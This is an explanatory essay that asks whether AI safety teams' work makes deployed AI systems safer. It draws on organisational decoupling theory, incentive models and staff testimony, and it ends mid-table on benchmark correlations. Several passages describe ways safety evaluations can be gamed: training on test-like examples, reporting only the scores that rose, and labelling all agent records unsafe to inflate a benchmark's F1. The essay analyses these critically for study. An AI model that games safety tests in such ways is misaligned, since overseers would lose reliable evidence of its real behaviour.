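# Whether the work of AI safety teams makes deployed AI systems safer

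## What safety teams do and how their work could reach a deployed system

An AI safety team is a group of employees at an AI company whose stated job is to make the company's systems safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, all employ such people. They run experiments, write tests, build filters, draft rules and publish reports. Outsiders mostly see this output and can rarely tell whether the team has made the model they use less likely to harm them or to help someone harm others.

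A safety team can publish more papers and run more tests every year without changing how the product behaves. It is an open question how often this happens at AI companies and whether individual employees' career rewards help cause it. Sociologists and safety scientists have studied the same problem in hospitals, schools, charities and industrial workplaces for nearly fifty years, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

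### The teams and the systems

Job titles vary between companies, but the work is broadly similar. Alignment researchers study how to train a model to do what its developers and users intend, and how to notice when it does not. Other staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards engineers build the filters and monitoring between the model and its users. Policy staff write the rules of use and the company's safety framework, which sets out which test results should trigger which precautions. Before a launch, staff also write a report, often called a system card, that describes the tests and their results.

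This work aims to make the whole deployed system safer. That system is the model together with its safeguards and monitoring, whether the users are customers or the company's own staff. The model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn one text into another. Around it, the company adds standing instructions placed before every conversation, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), limits on who may use which functions, and monitoring that lets staff spot misuse and suspend accounts. The same model can be fairly safe behind one set of filters and unsafe behind another. A team can therefore make a system safer without changing the model, and a careless change to the instructions can undo safety gains from training.

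### Five steps from reward to behaviour

Safety work usually reaches users through five steps: an employee's reward, the choice of work, a finding, a release decision, and the system's behaviour in use. An invented example shows how these steps connect.

A researcher has a performance review in four months, and her manager will ask what she has produced. She could build a public set of medical exam questions, which other laboratories might adopt and cite. Or she could test how her company's next chatbot handles drug interactions in long conversations, though few people outside the company would hear about the work. Her manager values fixing problems before launch, so she picks the second project.

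A safety researcher writes 400 simulated conversations. In each, a user mentions taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and many messages later asks what to take for back pain. In 36 of them (9%), the model recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. Her finding has not yet made any user safer.

The launch is ten days away. The managers who decide on it can delay it, ship the model and mention the problem in the launch report, or require a mitigation, a change to the system that reduces the risk. They choose the mitigation. Engineers add a filter that inserts a warning when the drug's name appears. When the researcher repeats her test, the model gives the dangerous advice in 4 of 400 conversations.

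Suppose 10,000 users a month then have a conversation of this kind. The repeated test suggests that dangerous answers will fall from 900 a month to 100. But half of these users write "Coumadin", a brand name that the filter does not recognise. Their rate stays at 9%, so they receive 450 dangerous answers and the other half receive 50, for a total of 500. The work still prevents 400 dangerous answers a month, half of the 800 that the test scores implied.

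The project could have failed earlier. Under a different manager, the researcher would have built the exam instead. If her test conversations had been shorter, she would have found nothing, and if the launch date had been firmer, her result might have become a paragraph in the report. Such losses multiply, so if each of the four links between the five steps held 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 24% of well-rewarded effort would reach users (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because later steps also affect earlier ones. Researchers who see managers ignore findings learn to choose work that doesn't depend on managers. Some research pays off only in later systems.

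### Decoupling

Organisation theorists use the word decoupling for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal activity and the result that activity is meant to produce. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which Meyer and Rowan tried to explain why modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. They argued that organisations adopt these structures to gain legitimacy, because society comes to expect them of any responsible organisation. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. Adopting the structures brings an organisation trust, money and protection from blame, and it would look negligent without them.

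They give safety departments as one example. Formal safety rules, departments and programmes protect a company against the charge of negligence. A No Smoking sign does this even if nobody enforces it. Accountants value a safety department at what such departments cost elsewhere, even if nobody can measure what it contributes.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid checking such structures closely because doing so would put their failures on record. Organisations instead delegate the work to professionals with little oversight, and let data on results go unseen. They also state their goals in terms of activity, so hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". The organisation keeps running because people assume that their colleagues are competent and mean well. Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in the structure often work hard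 behind the scenes to make things work.

Meyer and Rowan place organisations along a range, from producers whose output customers can easily judge to bodies such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise. An AI company seems to sit at both ends. Customers notice within hours if a new model writes worse code, but hardly any can tell whether it has become less likely to give dangerous advice in one conversation out of a thousand. If the theory is right, decoupling should be more common in a company's safety work than in its work on capabilities. However, the 1977 article only illustrates the theory and proposes studies; it doesn't test it. Its prediction that organisations like schools keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum also fits AI badly, since the leading AI companies test their models constantly and publish many of the results.

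Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, give a better account of organisations that measure a great deal. They distinguish policy–practice decoupling, where a rule or role exists but people do not carry it out, from means–ends decoupling, where people carry it out but it does not produce the intended result. They argue that growing demands for accountability have made means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential of the two.

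Suppose the company in the example adopts a rule that every new version must pass a drug-interaction test before release. If busy staff skip the test for a minor update, that is policy–practice decoupling. It is means–ends decoupling if they test every version and file every result, but the test consists of single questions that the model has answered correctly for two years, while the dangerous advice appears only in long conversations. An auditor who checks whether the company follows its own rule will find the first problem but miss the second, because in that case the company is following the rule.

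According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor activity whose link to results is unclear become more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. A safety team that followed this pattern would add review committees, rewrite the framework often, and spend more hours documenting tests than fixing the problems they reveal. These are predictions, and an AI company could rewrite its framework often simply because the technology changes quickly.

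Some evidence that both gaps occur comes from outside AI. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. The interviews showed that some plans stayed symbolic because nobody put them into practice, while others were put into practice without a clear tie to the charity's purpose. The first kind of gap can come from a lack of capacity as well as a lack of will, so a skipped safety test is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. The study relies largely on what directors reported about their own organisations, so it is better evidence that the two patterns exist than of how much harm they do.

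Bromley and colleagues also repeat the accounting scholar Michael Power's suggestion from the 1990s that it is a warning sign when an organisation sets up units solely to handle audits. An AI company might likewise have a group that only answers outside requests for evidence of safety. The sign is weak by itself, since such a group may free the engineers to work on the system.

### Safety work and the safety of work

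The closest parallel to an AI safety team is probably the safety department of an industrial firm. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", meaning activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", meaning the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries. Because prevention is extremely hard to measure, people come to accept evidence of safety work in place of evidence that it prevents injuries.

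In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) say that four things directly affect whether a worker gets hurt: the surroundings, the people nearby, the way the task is done, and the tools. A risk assessment or an induction course affects safety only through a chain of causes. The course has to change what workers know, which has to change what they do, which has to change the danger. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a given chain holds, as with a 26-page method statement Provan had seen for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

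Rae and Provan sort safety work into four kinds. *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post that criticizes their scheme, summarizes them: social safety affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety proves safety to outsiders, administrative safety sets and follows rules, and physical safety changes the work environment. For an AI company, the deployed system corresponds to the work environment, so physical safety includes changes to software.

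| Kind of safety work | At an AI company | In the warfarin example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Staff talks, pledges, discussion groups | The researcher presents her result to the whole company |
| Demonstrated | Launch reports, published scores, replies to regulators | The launch report gives the 9% and 1% figures |
| Administrative | Checklists, risk registers, sign-offs | The drug test becomes a required item before release |
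| Physical | Retraining, filters, access limits, monitoring | The filter inserts a warning |

Only the filter changes what a user reads, but the other kinds of safety work can still be useful. A launch report lets a pharmacist outside the company notice that nobody tested brand names. A checklist keeps the drug test running after the researcher has moved to another job. Social safety work is the hardest to justify by its effects, and Provan and Rae hardly try. Rae had never met anyone who seriously believed that a "safety moment", a short statement about safety at the start of a meeting, made people safer. He still thought it had a purpose, because it puts safety first for five minutes in a day when businesses otherwise trade it against other aims.

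Rae and Provan suggest that safety work may be necessary even where it prevents no injuries, because without it a firm could not convince others that it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its business. This benefits the firm, but whether it benefits users depends on whether the firm really is doing enough. If a launch report reassures regulators about a system that is no safer than before, it helps the company get permission to operate without benefiting the public.

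For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing. When they sorted the tasks into the four kinds of safety work, they found plenty of administrative, demonstrated and social work but an absence of work directed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was for, and line managers' aims took priority over the professionals' advice.

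Twelve people is a small sample, and the study did not track injuries. There is also good reason to expect AI companies to do better, because a safety adviser on an industrial site seldom controls the machinery, whereas a safeguards engineer can write the filter and an alignment researcher may help train the model that ships. The finding probably applies best to AI safety staff who write policies and reports.

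AI companies also can't assume that safety methods borrowed from older industries have been shown to work there. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) argues that the field lacks an empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety over any other. One of its examples is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power rely on safety cases, yet the manifesto reports that there is little or no research on whether they lead to safer systems. This lack of research is not evidence that safety cases fail. It is hard to know which safety work makes a big difference, though Rae himself told the inspectors that some of it plainly does.

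*Smoke screen safety* rejects all four categories, arguing that safety is about helping people tackle risk. The objection has some force for AI. Teaching nurses when to distrust a chatbot could prevent harm without changing the chatbot, but the four categories have no obvious place for such training.

### Effective work, sincere work and safetywashing

Safety work is effective to the extent that deployed systems behave more safely than they would have without it. How they would have behaved is often different from how they behaved before. Suppose a doctor would have reported the warfarin problem two months after launch, and the company would then have added the same filter. The researcher's work prevented 400 dangerous answers a month for two months, or 800 in all. If another team was about to run the same test that week, she prevented almost none, however good her test was. The effect can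 also be negative, for example if a clumsy filter blocks every question about medicines and sends users to a worse source. Research that improves only later systems is effective once it improves them. A procedure that adds no safety is ineffective, however carefully staff follow it. A manager choosing between projects should compare their expected effects, since a sensible project can fail through bad luck.

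This definition does not include motive. A researcher who worries deeply about harm to patients can spend a year refining a test that nobody consults at release. A colleague who mainly wants a promotion may notice that a vice-president keeps asking about medical errors, spend an afternoon adding the brand names to the filter, and prevent another 400 dangerous answers a month. The safety professionals studied by Provan and colleagues need not have been cynical, and for Meyer and Rowan, decoupling depends on good faith.

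Motive helps explain why ineffective work persists. An employee shows engagement when she does work so that others see her taking part in safety. She need not deceive anyone, and the work may turn out to be useful. Safetywashing is presenting work or progress as a gain in safety when it is not one. When it is deliberate, a company's leaders know, or could easily find out, that the system is no safer, and they let customers or regulators believe otherwise. Either can occur without the other. Leaders who sincerely want safe products may run a department full of people showing engagement, and a cynical company may exaggerate the results of researchers doing excellent work.

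Research on corporate responsibility suggests that outsiders should be slow to infer intent when a company's actions don't match its stated commitments. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews concerning 17 multinational companies and concluded that this gap, known as decoupling, can be intentional or can emerge without anyone planning it. An unplanned gap could arise quite easily in an AI company. Each researcher might pick the project that will look best at review time, each manager might add up the projects, and the communications staff might publish the total as a measure of the company's commitment to safety, giving the public a false picture without anyone having lied.

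## How pay, promotion and status shape the choice of safety work

In the warfarin example, the researcher tested the chatbot because her manager valued fixing problems before launch. Under a manager who valued citations, she would probably have written the medical exam instead, even if she cared just as much about patients. Pay, promotion and status influence such choices. Two models from economics explain how, and limited testimony and survey evidence suggest which kinds of work these incentives favor at AI companies.

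### One employee, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should reward someone who has several tasks when some are much easier to measure than others. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both can be right, because a reward changes how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

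The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher. Let t₁ be her effort on visible output, such as papers and test scores, and t₂ her effort on reducing the risk from the deployed system. Effort costs her time and energy, and a simple formula for the cost is

½(t₁² + t₂²) + γt₁t₂

Because of the squared terms, each extra hour on a task is harder for her than the last. The number γ (gamma) measures how much working on one task makes the other harder. If γ is zero, working on a paper does not make it harder to work on the product. As γ approaches 1, the tasks increasingly draw on the same hours and energy.

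She gains β₁ for each unit of effort on visible output and β₂ for each unit of effort on risk reduction. These rewards include anything she values, from a bonus to colleagues' respect or the satisfaction of preventing harm. She puts effort into each task until a little more would cost her exactly as much as it brings in:

β₁ = t₁ + γt₂

β₂ = t₂ + γt₁

The first equation gives t₁ = β₁ − γt₂. Substituting this into the second and collecting terms gives

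t₂ = (β₂ − γβ₁) / (1 − γ²)

By symmetry, t₁ = (β₁ − γβ₂) / (1 − γ²). Because β₁ has a minus sign in the formula for t₂, a higher reward for visible output lowers her effort on risk reduction, even when the reward for risk reduction stays the same.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and β₂ stays at 0.6 while the company gradually raises the reward for visible output:

| Reward for visible output (β₁) | Effort on visible output (t₁) | Effort on risk reduction (t₂) | Total effort |
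|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Under the new reward, the researcher works 50% harder than before, publishes three times as much, and no longer makes the product safer. A manager who looked only at her hours and publications would think the reward had worked very well.

The result holds only if the two tasks compete. If γ were zero, she would put 0.6 into risk reduction whatever the company paid for papers. If γ were negative, each task would make the other easier, and rewarding papers would increase her work on risk. At γ = −0.5, for example, t₂ rises from 1.2 to 1.6 as β₁ goes from 0.6 to 1.2. That could happen if writing up the 400 warfarin conversations for publication led her to notice that the filter misses brand names. Much of the disagreement about whether safety teams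 should publish is probably about γ. The work of fixing a model the company is about to ship overlaps heavily with writing a paper on that model's failures, but much less with writing one on a small experimental model.

### When to weaken a reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom advise an employer to weaken the reward for the measurable task if it competes with something valuable that the employer can't measure. Say a unit of effort on visible output is worth B₁ to the company and a unit of effort on risk reduction is worth B₂. The company can measure visible output perfectly but cannot observe risk reduction at all, so the researcher does the latter only for her own reasons. With the cost formula above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's equation for the best reward then reduces to

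β₁ = B₁ − γB₂

If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and γ is 0.5, the company should pay 0.5 for visible output, half its value. If risk reduction is worth 2 instead, the company should pay nothing extra for visible output. When employees dislike uncertain pay, errors in measuring visible output lower the best reward further.

The advice is stronger where the hard-to-measure part of the job is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a builder and can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but has no good measure of courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, so that the two don't compete for the same person's time.

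Flat pay works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only because they assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will divide that effort as the employer asks. This seems reasonable for researchers who joined a safety team because they worry about AI, but less so for someone who took the job mainly for the salary.

A bigger problem is that the advice assumes the company wants to reduce the risk. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm falls mostly on users. A company that counted only its own gains might set B₂ close to zero, and the formula would then give a reward of 1.0 for visible output, as in the middle row of the table. An outsider who sees only a strong reward for papers therefore cannot tell whether it comes from a badly designed promotion system or from a well-designed one at a company that cares more about its reputation than about the risk.

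Evidence from ordinary firms suggests that employers set rewards roughly in line with the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a large sales bonus would lead salaried managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. They also cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. These cases don't show how far employees shift their effort when rewards change, and none involves researchers.

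### Employers who see only the papers

Even if a company rewards its employees more equally, they will still think about their next job. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999) modeled a worker who receives no bonus and works hard only to influence what employers believe about her talent. Her output in each period is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck. Nobody, including her, knows her talent exactly, and employers can't observe her effort. They use her output to revise their estimate of her talent, then set her next wage accordingly.

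An employee gains more from extra effort when employers know less about her talent. If h is the precision of their current estimate (one divided by its variance) and k is the precision with which output reveals talent, a new observation gets a weight of k / (h + k) in the revised estimate. If both equal 1 for a new recruit, one extra unit of output raises the estimate of her talent by 0.5. After nine observed projects, h has risen to 10, and the same extra output raises the estimate by only 1/11, or about 0.09. Holmstrom concludes that young people tend to overwork because employers are still unsure of their talent.

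Employers know that a recruit has good reason to work unusually hard, and they allow for it when they judge her output. She still has to work that hard, because if she slowed down they would think she was less talented. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. In *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, Heinsalu (2018) corrected several mathematical errors in Holmstrom's article and found that its results stay qualitatively the same.

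Holmstrom's model has to be extended to cover safety research, because the worker in it produces only one kind of output. Outside employers can read a safety researcher's papers, but they usually can't see the filter she built, the tests she ran on an unreleased model, or the launch she helped to delay. Her product work therefore barely affects their estimate of her talent, which rests almost entirely on her papers.

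The two models can be combined. Suppose a company rewards papers and risk reduction equally, at 0.6 each, and the prospect of a better job elsewhere adds 0.4 to the value of papers. The researcher's total reward for papers, β₁, is then 1.0, and her effort on risk reduction falls from 0.40 to 0.13, even though the company's promotion rules favor neither. To restore the original balance, the company would have to cut its own reward for papers to 0.2.

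If this is right, the incentive to publish papers should be strongest among junior staff and people who expect to leave soon, and weakest at companies that publish little. It should also be stronger for papers with one or two authors than for papers with fifty, since outsiders can more easily tell who did the work. Holmstrom argues that career concerns can also put an employee's attitude to risk in conflict with the firm's. For example, a safety researcher might avoid a test that will probably find nothing, even if a clean result would be very useful to the people deciding whether to launch.

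The outside job market could also reward product work. Holmstrom concludes that career motives can help or harm, depending on how closely a worker's reputation tracks what she contributes. AI safety is a fairly small field in which many people have worked together, so an interviewer can ask a former colleague what a candidate changed. The more employers rely on what former colleagues know, the more weight they give to product work, and the weaker the incentive to write papers.

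### What staff say their companies reward

Evidence from inside OpenAI partly contradicts the prediction about papers. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher there, described its rewards in a 2025 public discussion of why AI companies leave much of their safety research unpublished. He said OpenAI rewards people more for putting interventions into the world than for giving papers to academics. He added that the company explicitly encourages safety work that also improves capabilities, and that colleagues are generally confused when he says it is desirable for safety work not to improve them.

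Gao expects to get fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he thinks matters most in the long run. He does it anyway, and describes himself as far more willing than most people to ignore such incentives. He guesses that these incentives would make OpenAI a much less pleasant place for most people who tried to work on the same problems.

Gao had never met resistance to publishing research that draws attention to the risk of human extinction, but another participant said they had met it on several projects at OpenAI. Gao attributed the shortage of such papers to how few people at the company had an incentive to do the research. If he is right, incentives limit this work when people choose what to research, long before there are any results to publish or suppress.

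These are one employee's impressions of the company in 2025, given in informal comments without promotion records to support them. They still deserve some weight, because Gao was writing about his own employer and had little obvious reason to exaggerate a penalty he was choosing to accept.

A larger study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), covers product managers, who decide what a product team works on and when the product ships. It draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, followed by a survey of 303 people in product-management roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All of them used generative AI at work or were building it into products. The interviews covered what helped people use AI responsibly and what stopped them.

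One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, wanted a promotion but could not get one without shipping a product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Others described a conflict between the short-term results their companies measure, such as launches and growth, and longer-term aims such as preventing harm. In the survey, 37% of respondents said a lack of incentives made responsible use harder. A larger share, 77%, said they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsibility looked like.

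In the same survey, about 47% of respondents said they considered and protected data privacy, 25% audited their AI tools, and 14% did adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system misbehave. After allowing for industry and firm size, Smith and colleagues found that people who reported clear workplace incentives for responsible use were more likely to take six of the eight precautions, including audits and adversarial testing. For privacy measures and for documenting data and models, the difference was too small to rule out chance. This pattern makes sense because one person can read a privacy policy in an afternoon, while an audit needs colleagues, money and a manager's approval.

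This does not prove that incentives cause audits, because the same people reported both the conditions and the precautions, and a company that takes the subject seriously may well introduce both at once. Leadership commitment, written principles and formal policies were associated with all eight precautions, so pay and promotion may not be the most important condition. Google funded the research, and a large technology company circulated the call for interviewees. The most important limitation is that the participants were not safety staff, and many worked outside the technology industry.

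The study helps explain the position of safety staff. A safety researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing may be asking a product manager to delay a launch that the manager's promotion depends on. Some managers also assumed that others had already dealt with the matter. One, called Peter in the study, trusted that colleagues had approved a tool as responsible before it reached him. The mere existence of a safety team can make this assumption more common.

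Status can matter as much as promotion. In *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent* (September 2026), the Reuters reporter Seetharaman described video testimonies that the non-profit Palisade Research had collected from current and former staff of AI companies. The staff said the companies celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution. Their accounts agree with Gao's remark about respect and come from more than one company.

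Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams were over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. People who urge caution are also likely to notice when others get more praise. Still, the claim is unsurprising, since a new model brings in customers and a warning delays them.

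### Papers, quick fixes and capabilities

These accounts describe at least three distortions, and a company could have one without the others. The warfarin researcher's options show how they differ.

If she cares most about her reputation with outside employers, she writes the public medical exam. Other laboratories use it and she becomes known, but the chatbot still recommends ibuprofen to people on warfarin. Critics of safety research usually have this distortion in mind. Going by Gao's account, it is probably not the main one at OpenAI.

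If her company rewards shipped interventions, she builds the filter before the launch and lists it in her performance review. Users are better off, but she has little reason to return to the filter. Checking whether it catches brand names would not give her another launch to list, and it might show that the original fix was only half as good as everyone believed. The two-task model applies here too, since shipping safeguards is easy to measure and making them effective is hard to measure.

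If her company favoured safety work with commercial benefits, she might instead propose making the model better at remembering what users said many messages ago. That could well reduce the warfarin problem, because the model would be more likely to recall the drug when the user asked about back pain. Managers would be glad to fund the work because it would also make the chatbot more useful to every customer. But the same improvement could help a criminal use the model to plan a long attack on a computer network. The system becomes safer overall only if the reduction in harm outweighs the added risk, and her employer has a commercial reason to look harder at the benefits than at the risks.

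Some of the most valuable safety work may also improve capabilities, so a company can reasonably welcome the overlap. But a project without that overlap, such as one that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often or one that delays a release, has to compete for staff and computing time with projects that help both safety and sales. Under these rewards, it will usually lose, even when it would prevent more harm.

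Counting papers would reveal only the pull towards publication. At a company that rewards shipping, the safety team might publish almost nothing and still spend most of its time on shallow fixes. At a company that rewards capabilities, the product and the list of safety projects could both grow quickly while dangerous uses became easier. Anyone studying whether career rewards are causing decoupling therefore has to find out what the company rewards before deciding what to measure.

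Rewards can also change a team without changing anyone's behaviour. In a team of 20, ten people might do quick product fixes while the other ten study problems that will matter in later systems. If the company promotes three people from the first group and one from the second, three of the four new managers will have built their careers on quick fixes. Those three will probably hire people like themselves and judge the next round of promotions by the work they know best. After a few rounds the team's priorities could be very different, even though everyone has sincerely followed their own view of what matters.

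### Conviction and shipped safeguards

Many people who work on AI safety would object that they don't do it mainly for pay or status. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, he says he would leave if he did not believe his work was directly reducing such risks. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys.

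That fear gives employees some power. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios report on employees who worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to release safely. The Axios report draws on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. People who cared only about promotion would be unlikely to challenge their leaders over this. If enough valued staff threaten to leave, safety also becomes a business concern, which raises B₂ in the formula above.

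Conviction also helps in the two-task model, because it raises β₂ and so raises effort on risk reduction, but the reward for visible output still reduces that effort. With γ at 0.5, every 0.1 that the company adds to β₁ lowers effort on risk reduction by about 0.07, however strong the researcher's conviction, until she stops doing that work altogether. If the company doubled β₁ from 0.6 to 1.2, her β₂ would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 to keep her effort on risk reduction at 0.40. Someone who hardly cares about promotion is different, because that person's β₁ is small to begin with. Gao may be such a person, but by his own account he is unusual.

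Researchers may also deceive themselves without meaning to. Someone who wants both to reduce risk and to be promoted will find it easy to believe that the rewarded project improves safety more than the alternative, especially when nobody can measure the effect of either. Mary Phuong, who also works at Google DeepMind, tells viewers of the Palisade videos that they should absolutely distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her. Her warning applies equally when employees judge their own work.

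A more practical reply is that rewarding shipped safeguards can be good, because a filter that prevents half of the dangerous answers helps patients more than an excellent paper that prevents none. A research team promoted only for papers can ignore the product for years, whereas one promoted for changing the product has to talk to engineers, meet launch dates and find out what the system does in use. By Gao's account, OpenAI has moved in this direction. That strengthens the steps between reward and behaviour where the invented researcher's work could have been lost.

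How well rewards encourage useful safety work depends on what the company counts. If it counts safeguards, staff will ship many of them, and some will do very little. If it counts the fall in dangerous answers among real users, the researcher has a reason to go back and add the brand names that a safeguard missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point about factories, where piece rates are fairly rare and often come with careful quality checks. These checks let the employer reward quality, which is otherwise hard to measure. In safety work, though, the most serious harms may be so rare that a team that did nothing for a year could see the same figures as one that did excellent work.

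Companies have also tried to reward commitment more directly. MIT Technology Review's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* reported in 2020 that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its charter, which says the company's purpose is safe development for the benefit of humanity. After three days at the office and nearly three dozen interviews, the reporter still found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it operated. This doesn't show that the pay rule failed, since the gap might have been wider without it. But adherence to a charter is hard to measure, and the easiest way for an employee to demonstrate it is to show engagement. Whether better pay and promotion rules could do more depends partly on how companies organise safety work as a whole.

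None of these studies and accounts links the pay or promotion of safety staff to how deployed systems later behaved. None compares the harm prevented by employees promoted for papers with the harm prevented by employees promoted for safeguards. The claim that career rewards make AI systems less safe than they could be is plausible, but it is still an inference from theory and testimony.

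## Safety measures that can improve while systems do not

A company that wants to reward safer products can't count harms that never happened, so it relies on proxy measures, which are quantities people track in place of the deployed system's safety because they are easier to observe. The researcher's 400 warfarin conversations provide one such measure. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, provide many more. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's own tests as proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation that might arise.

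According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Before anyone is rewarded for raising a score, it usually rises and falls with what it measures, because the same causes affect both. Rewards encourage people to look for the easiest way to raise the score, which may do little to improve what it measures. In the two-task model, researchers neglected the product to write papers. Under Goodhart's law, even researchers who work on the product can raise its score without improving the product itself.

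A good score can be very cheap. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and say whether each record is safe or unsafe. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or running programs.) Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

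F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records in R-Judge are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A team whose promotions depended on R-Judge might do well by making its model label every record unsafe.

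### How a score loses its link to safety

A company can report better safety scores without making its systems safer by publishing only the scores that rose. Suppose it runs ten safety tests on a new model that is no safer than the last one, and each score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. At least three scores will rise about 95% of the time, so the launch report can nearly always present three improvements using correct figures.

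Training a model on examples like those in a safety test changes its behavior mainly in situations that resemble the test. Engineers could add thousands of conversations like the researcher's 400 to the chatbot's training data. The chatbot might then stop giving dangerous answers on her test but still give them when users phrased things differently. The company would also have lost a way of finding the problem.

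A test can cover too little even when nobody is rewarded for its score or tampers with it. The warfarin filter missed the brand name because the test did not include it, so the test showed a 1% rate of dangerous answers when the real rate was 5%. Rewarding employees for the test score then makes the gap last. If the team halves the rate on the test to 0.5%, the real rate falls only to 4.75%, which prevents 25 of the 500 dangerous answers a month. If someone adds the brand name to the filter and it works equally well there, the real rate falls to 1%, which prevents 400, but the test score does not change. An employee judged by the test score gets credit only for the first improvement.

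### Safety scores that follow capabilities

Much of the current criticism of safety benchmarks goes back to Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who asked in *Safetywashing* whether these benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, without any work by its safety team.

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its value on that sum:

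capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model of the time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues set the scale so that higher meant safer, then compared the models' order on it with their order by capabilities score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

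ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Five invented models, with 5 as the highest rank, give this result:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

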